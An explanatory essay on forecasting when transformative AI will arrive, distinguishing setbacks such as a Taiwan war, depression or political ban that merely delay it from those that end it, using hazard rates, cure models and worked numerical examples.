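# Setbacks that would delay advanced AI by decades without preventing it

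## Forecasting the date of an event that may never happen

Transformative AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work for no more than it costs to pay people to do it. It might never arrive, so a forecast of its arrival date has to divide probability among early dates, late dates and never. A war over Taiwan (the West's biggest source of advanced chips), a long economic depression, or a public or political backlash against the technology could each delay its arrival by a long time, but normally wouldn't prevent it.

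It is easy to confuse an event that happens late with one that never happens. Suppose that Ana and Ben both say there is a 20% chance of no transformative AI by 2060. Ana is thinking of a war or an economic slump that stops the work for decades before it resumes. Ben is thinking of a future in which nobody ever builds transformative AI, perhaps because the problem is too hard or because governments permanently ban it. Anyone who asks them only about 2060 will conclude that they agree.

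### Reading a date distribution

Ana and Ben each have a date distribution, a forecast that spreads probability over all possible arrival dates and puts any remainder on never. It is easiest to read cumulatively, as the probability that the event will have happened by each year. Here are invented figures for both. To keep things simple, Ben puts no probability on dates after 2060.

| By the end of | Ana | Ben |
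|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 36% | 36% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 80% | 80% |
| 2075 | 90% | 80% |
| 2100 | 97% | 80% |
| Ever | 100% | 80% |

The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, which is 2040 in both columns. The 90th percentile is the date by which it reaches 90%. Ana's is 2075, but Ben has none because his column never rises above 80%. The tail is the part of the distribution on late dates. "Late" has no fixed starting point, but if the tail begins after 2060, it contains a fifth of Ana's probability and none of Ben's.

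Ben's probabilities over calendar years add up to 80%. This is not an arithmetical mistake, because he assigns the other 20%, called his never-mass, to the event never happening.

Any never-mass above zero, even one chance in a thousand, leaves a forecaster without a usable mean waiting time. To work out a mean, Ben would multiply each possible wait by its probability and add up the results. In the cases where transformative AI does arrive, his average wait from the end of 2026 is about 12 years, but he also needs a number for the other 20%. If he uses 1,000 years as a stand-in, the overall mean is about 210 years. If he uses a million, it is about 200,000. No finite stand-in is right. A short forum note, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, sets out the two formal options. He can treat never as a date at infinity, which makes the mean infinite, or treat the date as having no value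 in those cases, which makes the mean undefined.

The median is still usable, because it depends only on when the cumulative probability passes one half. Ben's stays at 2040 whatever probability he enters for "never", unless that probability reaches 50%, which would leave the median undefined. A 90th percentile is undefined once the probability of "never" exceeds 10%.

Some people avoid the problem by reporting a conditional figure, the mean or median assuming the event happens at some point. This is legitimate, but it gives a different number. Ben's conditional median is about 2037, three years earlier than his actual median, because conditioning excludes the one-fifth probability he gave to the event never happening.

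The gap between the median date if an event happens and the overall median date can be much larger in real forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts was asked in April and May how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen and, if so, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's answers therefore imply only a 40% chance by the headline year of 2050, and the unconditional median falls somewhere in the later 2050s. Combining the medians of two separate questions is rough, so the exact year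 deserves little trust. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and the panel failing to agree on whether it has arrived, and the two answers give no way to separate these possibilities.

### The chance in any one year

Another way to describe the same forecast is by its arrival rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. This description is often more useful when something might interrupt progress. Statisticians call the arrival rate the hazard rate.

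If an event has a constant arrival rate of 8% a year, applied continuously, the probability that it has still not happened after *t* years is *e* to the power −0.08*t*. This falls to one half at the median wait, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.08, or about 8.7 years. (A once-a-year lottery with an 8% chance of winning has a slightly shorter median, 8.3 years, because it takes off the full 8% at once each year.) Even this simple forecast has a long right tail, with a mean of 12.5 years (1/0.08) and a 90th percentile of about 29 years.

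At a constant rate, a long wait also doesn't make the event more likely to happen soon. If 8.7 years pass without it, the median wait from that point is another 8.7 years.

If the rate is constant, the chance that the event still hasn't happened shrinks towards zero, so there is no never-mass. There is some never-mass if the event may be impossible, as Ben thinks, or if the rate fades and does not recover. If the rate starts at 8% a year and halves every ten years, for example, it adds up to only about 1.15 over all future time, and the probability that the event never happens is *e* to the power −1.15, or about 32%. This is because the effort runs down, even though nobody proves the event impossible or forbids it. If the rate instead drops to zero for twenty years and then returns to 8% and stays there, the never-mass is zero, because a setback only delays the event when the rate recovers.

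Ana's and Ben's forecasts imply different arrival rates after 2060. Ana's chance of still waiting falls from 20% in 2060 to 10% in 2075, which is an arrival rate of about 4.6% a year. Ben's rate after 2060 is zero. Their forecasts also diverge well before 2060 if nothing happens. If there is still no transformative AI at the end of 2040, both will have used up half their probability. Ana will still think it is coming. Ben will have 30 percentage points left on the years to 2060 and 20 on never, so his probability of never will have doubled from 20% to 40%.

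### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters differ in which event they try to date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages: a system with the capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right. The definition of transformative AI adopted above refers to the first stage and adds a condition on cost. Other definitions are based on consequences. Holden Karnofsky's original 2016 definition, for example, requires a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

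Even allowing for that, forecasts vary widely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in about 2028 or 2029, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means the full range of human cognitive abilities. The expert panel's conditional median is 2050, about two decades later, but its target is demanding: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

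Some forecasts also leave out interruptions on purpose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, decided that its dates would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, for instance. Its forecasts are therefore close to a baseline forecast, a distribution of dates that assumes no major setback. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's authors, puts the chance of an "automated coder" at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The remaining 20% presumably reflects technical doubts, since the assumption already excludes political ones. To estimate the actual date, a reader has to account for possible setbacks as well.

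In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates, and that arguing over whose date is right is mostly the wrong debate. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that one of the others is closer to the truth. Many of those people also have broad distributions themselves, which are hidden when someone quotes a single year. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for short timelines. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030 and his 90th percentile is after 2050. Ord suggests that a smart policymaker who had all this explained to her would conclude that Kokotajlo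 has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Reaching 50% in about 12 years requires an average arrival rate of nearly 6% a year, while going from 50% to 90% over the following 88 years requires less than 2% a year. So Ord must think that if transformative AI has not arrived by the late 2030s, progress has probably been slower than expected and may stay slow. He must also put the probability that it never arrives at no more than 10%, because his interval leaves only 10% for all outcomes beyond 100 years, including never.

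The case for a broad forecast is weakest where it assumes that the disagreeing experts deserve similar weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. That seems a fair reason to give more weight to the faster forecasters, which would move the median earlier. It is much weaker evidence about the tail, because funding continued throughout those 18 months. The results therefore show who is good at extrapolating a trend, but very little about how likely something is to break it.

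### Who needs to tell late from never

An investor whose fund closes in 2045 can treat Ana's forecast and Ben's as identical, because the two are the same for every year that affects the fund's returns.

Someone building a safeguard is in a different position. A treaty with a working inspectorate, for example, is useful only if transformative AI arrives, and arrives after the treaty is ready. If the treaty will be ready at the end of 2040, Ana gives it a 50% chance of being used and Ben gives it 30%. If it will take until 2060, Ana still gives it 20%, and Ben sees no point in starting. They have the same median and give the same probability that transformative AI arrives by 2060, yet Ben should turn down projects that Ana should fund.

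Ord makes a related argument about slow projects in general. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. New research fields, institutions and treaties all take at least that long. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes the resulting advice, which is to build a portfolio of work that is useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040, with different people preparing for different dates.

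A late arrival would also come in a different world. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading AI companies, and unemployment may have turned the public strongly for or against the technology. He presents these as events that could happen during the extra years, but they could just as well cause the delay. Forecasters tend to set that possibility aside. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, largely assume that investment and improvement will continue. They list tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a long lull in research like those the field has been through before, but do not develop that scenario.

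## What makes a setback a delay rather than an end

A setback is a delay if transformative AI is still certain to arrive, given unlimited time. Otherwise it is an end, though that word is slightly strong, because the chance that transformative AI never arrives may be small.

The arrival rate makes this exact. Add up the yearly rates for all the years after the setback begins. If the total grows without limit, the setback is a delay. If it levels off at a finite number, the setback is an end, and the smaller the number, the larger the chance of never. (This assumes that the event would have come without the setback. If transformative AI is impossible anyway, a war cannot end it.)

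The test is standard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in studying whether human life has an upper limit, and includes a version for yearly data. The chance of still waiting after a number of years is the product of the chances of getting through each year without the event. If the chance of arrival is 10% in one year and 5% in the next, the chance of still waiting after both is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If the product levels off above zero as the years continue, that level is the probability that the event never happens. Statisticians sometimes call it the cure fraction, because in a medical trial it can be the share of patients who never relapse.

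Here are three invented series of yearly chances.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Still waiting after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted: 10% in year 1, zero for 50 years, then 10% every year | 90% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Halving: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Shrinking: 10%, then 10% divided by 2, by 3, by 4... | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |

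The halted series is a delay because its rate recovers, even though it looks the worst of the three after ten years. In the halving series, advanced AI probably never arrives, because the chances add up to only 0.2.

The shrinking series is formally a delay, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of still waiting takes about five billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining lifetime, to fall to 10%. A claim that a setback is a delay should therefore include an estimate of how long it will last.

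All of this applies to a single course of events. A forecaster considering long depressions in general may expect progress to resume after most but not all of them. The fraction after which it never resumes is the permanent share. *The standard cure model with a linear hazard* (2020) describes the usual way to model such a mixture, in which some cases never have the event and the rest have an ordinary arrival rate. Suppose the permanent share is 5%, and in the other 95% of cases the arrival rate returns at once to 8% a year. The probability that advanced AI never arrives then starts at 5% and, like Ben's, rises as the years pass without an arrival, reaching about 37% after 30 years.

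### Three questions about the world after a setback

Nobody can observe an infinite series of future arrival rates. In practice, the test comes down to three questions:

1. Do people who are able to rebuild survive?
2. Can they recover the knowledge and the industry?
3. Will someone again want to build it, and be free to?

A setback is an end if the answer to any of the three questions is permanently no. Otherwise, the arrival rate keeps recovering and the setback is a delay.

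For human survival, Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) treats extinction as the dividing line between a delay and an end. He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to kill everyone, and that humanity could survive even a pandemic that killed 95% of people. He calls the breakdown of global civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", because recovery would still be possible.

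Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but that would make rebuilding permanently impossible. He may be right that there isn't one, but failing to imagine one is fairly weak evidence. As he points out, every collapse in history has been local, and other advanced societies carried on, so we have no worldwide collapse to learn from.

The third question is the hardest for the setbacks considered here, since both the engineers and the textbooks would survive a depression or a political backlash. According to Bostrom, a permanent refusal would require enough people to turn against a process of innovation that currently looks very hard to stop. The refusal would have to cover every country and every underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcing it also could not itself transform the human condition, as a worldwide system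 of surveillance or mind control might.

That is a demanding list, but Bostrom later warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a temporary pause could become a "de facto permaban", perhaps because each new group of decision-makers has its own reasons to wait a bit longer. Under the test, the pause is a delay if every generation has the same 10% chance of going ahead, but an end if that chance halves each generation, even though nobody decided to make it permanent.

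The legal wording of a ban is a poor guide to whether it would delay advanced AI or prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a worldwide ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom notes that they still seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, so their plan would be a delay if it worked as they hope.

### The argument that interruptions only delay

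The most general argument for treating setbacks as delays is based on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. Applied to transformative AI, it has three premises:

1. Transformative AI is an important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
2. If scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every such capability. (This is the conjecture.)
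3. After the setback, development efforts do not effectively cease.

It follows that transformative AI arrives, and that the setback changes only the date.

The first premise is about physics and engineering. Bostrom advises doubters to check whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it is coming soon. Someone who thinks it will take fifty difficult steps has a reason to expect it late, but to think it will never arrive, they need a difficulty that people can't break into manageable steps. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. AI so far doesn't fit this description well, because it has advanced largely through trial and error.

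For the second premise, Bostrom argues that researchers' short-run choices affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones arrive eventually. Even if everyone neglects the direct route to a capability, instruments and general understanding keep improving until somebody gets there by an indirect route or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If a government stopped all AI research but allowed the rest of science to continue, it would still get faster computers and a better understanding of the brain, each of which would make AI research easier to restart.

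Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology and gives two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science and technology in general continue. He also allows that someone could accept the conjecture and still think development efforts will one day effectively cease.

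Bostrom's version of the conjecture covers only important basic capabilities. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, has a looser version, in which people eventually obtain all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A single pointless gadget that nobody ever builds would refute that version. Even Bostrom's version doesn't quite cover transformative AI as defined here, which has to do the work at or below human cost. He notes that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it, and a machine that could do every job at ten times the human wage would not meet the definition. The argument therefore also has to assume that costs will keep falling, which seems likely if development continues.

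### Technologies that nobody built

The most concrete objection is that societies sometimes decline to build things. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine could ruin the world should at least consider not building it, and that doing so is fairly ordinary. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, her examples of valuable fields that safety concerns have slowed include nuclear energy, geoengineering and much of genetics.

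The longest list comes from Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that many contemporaries thought were inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. Some look doubtful. Electric cars lost out to gasoline cars in the early 20th century, for instance, but poor batteries might explain that better than social preference.

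Many of these cases are delays. England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries before adopting them, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years, and Japan later built a modern army. The Soviet Union abandoned its plan for a national computer network, but Russians now have the internet. These examples are quite good evidence that a delay can last for centuries, but they are not evidence that a setback can stop a technology permanently.

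The remaining cases are technologies that still don't exist, such as bombs hundreds of times more powerful than any yet tested. Belzile and colleagues would call these right-censored observations, meaning we know only that the wait is longer than the time so far. A technology that hasn't appeared in eighty years might appear in year 200 or might never appear. This weakens both the objection and the conjecture, since nobody has watched any of these technologies for long enough to confirm that it will eventually be built.

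The most relevant precedent would be a useful and feasible technology that the whole world refused to develop for decades. Human genetic engineering was a reasonable candidate until 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins. AI would probably be harder to hold back, because companies can profit from it at every stage of its development.

Even so, Bostrom's argument that neglected routes become easy depends on the refusal being narrow. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers advanced AI, computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. If it held, it would also stop much of the general progress that is supposed to make a restart easy. Enforcement might also improve over time. A lasting ban this broad is probably the most plausible way for the conjecture to fail, and it is a reason to give some backlashes a nonzero chance of being permanent.

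### Lost know-how

People can also forget how to do things. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for predicting the positions of the Sun and Moon, by about the first century BC. Historians know of nothing as complex for more than a thousand years afterward. Bostrom accepts that some regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods, though he thinks the overall pattern of accumulation is unmistakable.

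The usual reply, that rediscovery is easier than discovery, works better for ideas than for industries. Survivors know that the thing is possible and have at least some of the records, and clockmakers did eventually build machines as complex as the Greek Antikythera mechanism without having it to copy. But making leading-edge chips takes thousands of specialized suppliers and a great deal of skill that nobody has written down, so a society could keep every research paper on AI and still need decades to rebuild the industry required to use them. Lost know-how is therefore a good reason to expect a longer delay. It is a reason to expect an end only if something keeps the industry from ever recovering, and past local losses don't show that this would happen.

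### Whether the conjecture assumes what it should show

Other critics object to the idea of inevitability itself. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that forecasts of transformative AI depend on philosophical beliefs about history at least as much as on technical knowledge. It traces those beliefs to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said he was more certain that a technological singularity would happen than how it would happen.

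Fisher and Severini credit Bostrom with a more modest position. He makes the outcome conditional on trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and calls both likely but not guaranteed. They still suspect that a belief in history's direction may have influenced his later work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) similarly criticizes an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for presenting AGI as the next in a series of historical ages instead of the result of recent investment decisions. If AGI depends on investment decisions, a setback that leads investors to stop could be permanent, because nothing guarantees that anyone will start again.

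Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines strong technological determinism as the view that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that view. He allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time or not at all. He claims only that a world that keeps up a broad development effort eventually gains the important capabilities.

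The words "effectively cease" are more open to the charge of circularity. If an effort counts as having effectively ceased whenever it is too small to succeed, the conjecture is true by definition and therefore useless. To avoid this, a forecaster has to measure effort separately from results, for instance by counting researchers and spending, and decide in advance how much is enough. Premise 3 then becomes an empirical claim, which could be false, about what people would do after a particular war, depression or backlash.

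The conjecture is best used as a default assumption. Someone who thinks a setback is an end should be able to explain what would permanently block a restart everywhere, which is hard to do for most setbacks. But a default assumption can't justify ruling out permanent setbacks entirely.

### Hard cases

Suppose that all work on AI stops in 2030 and resumes in 2330 at the old arrival rate. By the definition, this is a delay, just as a five-year funding slump is. Nobody alive today would notice the difference between a 300-year halt and a permanent one, so most people can reasonably ignore what happens after 2330 when they make plans. Forecasters should still count the halt as a delay, because the difference matters to anyone who cares about the long-term future. The more serious doubt is whether work would resume after ten generations without it. A forecaster who isn't sure should divide the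 probability between a very long delay and an end.

Setbacks might also recur. If a war or slump stops the work for 20 of every 30 years, and the arrival rate is 8% a year in the other 10, each cycle adds 0.8 to the total. The total then grows without limit, so even an endless series of setbacks is only a delay. The chance of still waiting after five cycles, or 150 years, is about 2%. But if each recovery is only half as strong as the one before, the total levels off at 1.6 and the chance that advanced AI never arrives is about 20%. Bostrom reaches the same result for civilizations that repeatedly collapse and rebuild. The pattern is certain to end eventually, in a breakthrough or extinction, unless the chance of it ending falls toward zero quickly enough.

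Recurring setbacks can also add up to an end if they come too often for rebuilding to finish. If it takes 15 years of uninterrupted rebuilding before anyone has a chance of success, and the good periods last only 10, then the arrival rate is always zero, even though each setback alone would only cause a delay. The cycle would have to be remarkably regular to last forever, though, since one gap of 30 years might be enough to break it.

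Extinction from an unrelated cause is harder to classify. Suppose a depression delays transformative AI by 40 years, and in the 35th year an asteroid kills everyone. The technology never arrives, though it probably would have without the depression. The depression should still count as a delay, and the asteroid as the end. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) explains why the two need separate treatment: if a model includes every competing risk, one of the events must eventually happen, but if it includes only one or a few, there is a positive chance that none of them ever does. For setbacks, this means calculating arrival rates assuming that people survive, and accounting for unrelated extinction separately. Otherwise a forecaster may count the asteroid twice, once in the permanent share of depressions and again in the general risk of extinction. A longer delay does leave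 more time for such a disaster. If the setback itself causes the extinction, as when a war over Taiwan becomes a nuclear war that nobody survives, it belongs in the permanent share of wars.

The last case is a forecasting question about whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2060. If it arrives in 2063, the question resolves as "no", just as it would if the technology never arrived. This is another example of right-censoring. The question's writer chose the closing date, which has no effect on the arrival rate in 2061. The setback that pushed arrival past 2060 was a delay, and the "no" resolution showed only that the technology had not arrived by then.

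## How a possible delay changes a date forecast

To work out what a possible setback does to the date of transformative AI, a forecaster starts from a baseline forecast and adds three inputs:

1. The chance that the setback comes before transformative AI does.
2. The length of the delay, if it comes first.
3. The permanent share, the fraction of cases in which progress never resumes.

The baseline has to leave the setback out, or the forecaster will count it twice. It can be hard to tell whether a published forecast does. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the dates the group's models produce from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which add the forecasters' own adjustments. A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, points out that the group's all-things-considered forecasts didn't mention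 a conflict over Taiwan, though the label suggests that they already account for wars and slumps. According to the post, a model can reasonably ignore outside shocks, so long as the forecaster flags the omission and ideally gives a probability for them.

The first input is the chance that a setback comes before transformative AI, because a later one delays nothing. People usually estimate something slightly different, the chance that a war or slump happens by some date. Suppose transformative AI has an arrival rate of 8% a year from the start of 2027, and there is a 10% chance of a war, spread evenly over 2027 to 2031. The chance that the war comes first is then 8.2%. If the same 10% is spread over 2042 to 2046, the chance is only 2.5%, because transformative AI has probably arrived by then.

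The length of the delay may be the least certain of the three. The Taiwan post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, and a much gloomier one in which world microprocessor production falls to its early-2000s level for about 15 years. If a war has a 20% chance of coming first, a delay of 20 months adds four months to the mean wait, and a delay of 15 years adds three years. Neither figure is an estimate of lost AI progress, which would also require a model of how much that progress depends on compute.

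### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. From the start of 2027, advanced AI arrives at a rate of 8% a year. A setback occurs at a rate of 2% a year, at most once, and prevents arrival for 25 years, after which the arrival rate returns to 8%.

While neither event has happened, the two rates add up to 10% a year. The setback accounts for a fifth of that, so it comes first in 20% of cases.

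A date forecast depends on whether advanced AI can still arrive after a setback. *Reflection on modern methods* (Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno, 2021) compares two ways of modeling what follows an event, using the records of 34,491 elderly patients in Spain who had broken a hip. In a competing-risks model, a patient's history ends at a second fracture or death, whichever comes first. In an illness-death model, a patient can still die after a second fracture. The two models gave almost identical estimates of how often each event came first, but only the illness-death model could show what happened to patients after a second fracture.

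The illness-death model is the right one for a temporary setback, with the setback as the illness and the arrival of transformative AI as the death. A competing-risks model of the example would correctly put the setback first in 20% of cases and arrival first in 80%. But it would leave out arrivals after a setback, so it would be a mistake to read the missing 20% as "never".

With a constant arrival rate, the average remaining wait is always 12.5 years, including on the day the setback strikes. In 20% of cases, the setback adds 25 years to that wait, so the overall mean rises by 5 years, to 17.5.

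For the median and the other percentiles, we need the chance of still waiting after *t* years. No halt can have ended in the first 25 years, so a case is still waiting if neither event has happened or if the setback came first. Writing exp(*x*) for *e* to the power *x*, this chance is:

exp(−0.1*t*) + 0.2 × (1 − exp(−0.1*t*)) = 0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−0.1*t*)

Setting this equal to one half gives a median of 9.8 years. After 25 years, some halts have ended and arrivals have resumed, so the formula becomes:

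exp(−0.08(*t* − 25)) − 0.8 × exp(−0.1(*t* − 25)) + 0.8 × exp(−0.1*t*)

At 45.4 years, the three terms are 0.196, 0.104 and 0.009, which gives a 10% chance that advanced AI has still not arrived. The 90th percentile is therefore 45.4 years, compared with 28.8 years in the baseline.

The table gives these results, along with those for longer and shorter halts. Everything else stays the same.

| Length of the halt | Median wait | Mean wait | 90th percentile | No arrival by the start of 2100 | Never |
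|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No setback | 8.7 years | 12.5 years | 28.8 years | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 9.8 | 14.5 | 34.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 25 years | 9.8 | 17.5 | 45.4 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 100 years | 9.8 | 32.5 | 118.8 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Permanent | 9.8 | None | None | 20.1% | 20% |

The 25-year halt makes it about five times as likely that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2100. It does not raise the chance that such AI never arrives, because the arrival rate recovers after the halt.

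### Why the median barely moves

A 25-year halt that comes before advanced AI in a fifth of cases moves the median date by only 13 months. This is because the median depends only on what happens before the cumulative probability of advanced AI reaches one half, and most of the halt's effect comes after that.

Without the setback, the median forecast for transformative AI is 8.7 years. Within that time, the setback strikes before transformative AI arrives in about 12% of cases. In most of those, transformative AI wouldn't have arrived within 8.7 years anyway. It would have arrived between the setback and the old median in only 3.6% of all cases. The setback therefore raises the share of cases without transformative AI at 8.7 years from 50% to 53.6%. Around that date, transformative AI arrives in a little over 3% of all cases each year, so the median moves 1.1 years later.

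The 90th percentile moves much further because the shortfall in arrivals is larger and arrivals are much slower. At 28.8 years, advanced AI has still not arrived in 24% of cases, instead of 10%. That share then falls by less than one percentage point a year, so it takes almost 17 years to reach 10%.

As the table shows, the length of the halt has no effect on the median once it exceeds 9.8 years, because the halt would still be under way at the median date. A forecaster who publishes only a median could therefore switch from expecting a 10-year halt after a war to expecting a permanent one without changing the published number. The forecast for 2100, 73 years away, is also the same for a 100-year halt and a permanent one.

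Several unlikely setbacks, or one very likely one, can move the median date a great deal, though a single unlikely setback moves it little. If the setback struck at 8% a year instead of 2%, it would come before advanced AI in half of all cases. The chance that advanced AI had not yet arrived would stay above 50% for the first 25 years, and the median would fall after the earliest halts had ended.

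### Where a never-mass can come from

There are two legitimate ways for the example to produce a never-mass.

The forecast depends partly on the share of setbacks that are permanent. If progress never resumes after 5% of setbacks, and the setback comes before advanced AI in 20% of cases, the probability that advanced AI never arrives is 5% of 20%, or 1%. The median stays at 9.8 years, and the 90th percentile rises only from 45.4 to 46.4 years. The chance that advanced AI has not arrived by the start of 2100 rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, and in two-fifths of those cases it never arrives. To get a 20% chance that advanced AI never arrives from this setback alone, a forecaster would have to believe that the setback is always permanent.

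The other is permanent ruin from an unrelated cause, such as an engineered pandemic that nobody survives. This can happen with or without the setback, but a delay leaves more time for it. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year until transformative AI arrives. In the baseline, ruin comes first in 0.1/8.1 of cases, or about 1.2%. With the 25-year setback (and no permanent share), the figure is about 1.7%. Multiplying the yearly risk by the mean wait gives roughly the same results, 1.25% for 12.5 years and 1.75% for 17.5 years. The true figures are slightly lower because ruin can happen only once.

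The two routes can also combine. The review *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) covers models in which a "cured" patient is safe from every event, and others in which the patient is safe only from the main event and a competing one can still happen. A world in which governments have permanently stopped AI is cured in the second sense, since transformative AI will not arrive but a pandemic still might. The review also warns against treating competing events as if they only cut observation short when estimating the chance of an event. Treating ruin this way in the example would give a 100% chance that transformative AI eventually arrives, when the true chance is about 98.3%.

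Bostrom lists this added exposure among the ways a deliberate pause could backfire. A pause gives the world more years of danger from existing AI, and from risks unrelated to AI, which more advanced systems might have reduced. The example calculation assumes that the risk of ruin stops counting once transformative AI arrives. If transformative AI is itself dangerous, a delay could still be worthwhile.

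The yearly risk can also change during a halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when an AI lab should pause, divides danger into a step hazard from advancing to new capabilities and a state hazard from remaining at the current level. A pause stops the step hazard. The state hazard continues, but in the model it shrinks as people learn. If the risk of ruin in the example shrinks by 5% a year under the same formula, a 25-year halt involves only as much total risk as 14.3 years at the initial yearly risk.

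The opposite seems at least as likely after a war. If the risk of ruin rose to 0.5% a year while the halt lasted, the never-mass would be about 3.5%. Bostrom also expects that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. For instance, systems just short of AGI could help people make bioweapons, and a halt at that stage would leave the world with those systems for longer. When the setback itself creates the extra danger, a forecaster can enter that danger as a higher yearly risk or as a larger permanent share, but shouldn't do both.

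### After the setback has struck

All these figures are for someone forecasting at the start of 2027. They change abruptly if the setback happens.

Suppose the setback strikes at the start of 2032. The day before, with neither the setback nor advanced AI having occurred, the median remaining wait is 9.8 years, the same as in 2027. The day after, it is about 33.7 years (the 25-year halt plus 8.7 years), which moves the median date from late 2041 to 2065. The forecast now includes the full length of the halt because the probability that the setback comes first has risen from 20% to 100%. If the setback has a 5% chance of being permanent, the probability that advanced AI never arrives also rises, from 1% to 5%.

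This makes it far more important to estimate the length of the halt accurately. Before 2032, adding ten years to the halt would have added two years to the mean wait and nothing to the median, but now it adds ten years to both. A shorter halt would likewise reduce both by the full difference. If it turned out in 2032 that arrivals would resume after five years, the median remaining wait would fall to 13.7 years.

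The forecast also has to account for how much of the halt has already passed. Ten years into the halt, 15 years of it remain, and the median remaining wait is 23.7 years. The example allows only one setback, so the forecaster can now ignore the 2% risk. In reality, another setback might follow, and the forecaster would have to estimate the three inputs again for that one.

A forecaster who gives a setback a one-in-five chance of coming before advanced AI should expect to move the median by 24 years one time in five, so a jump of that size doesn't mean the earlier forecast was bad.

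### Setbacks with a common cause

Adding up the delays from several setbacks usually overstates the total delay, because some of the setbacks would occur together.

Suppose a war and a depression each have a 10% chance of striking before transformative AI arrives, and there is a 5% chance of both. The chance of at least one is 10% + 10% − 5%, or 15%. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be only 1%, and the chance of at least one would be 19%. With a 5% chance of both, they are strongly linked, because a depression occurs in half of the cases with a war but in only about 6% of those without one.

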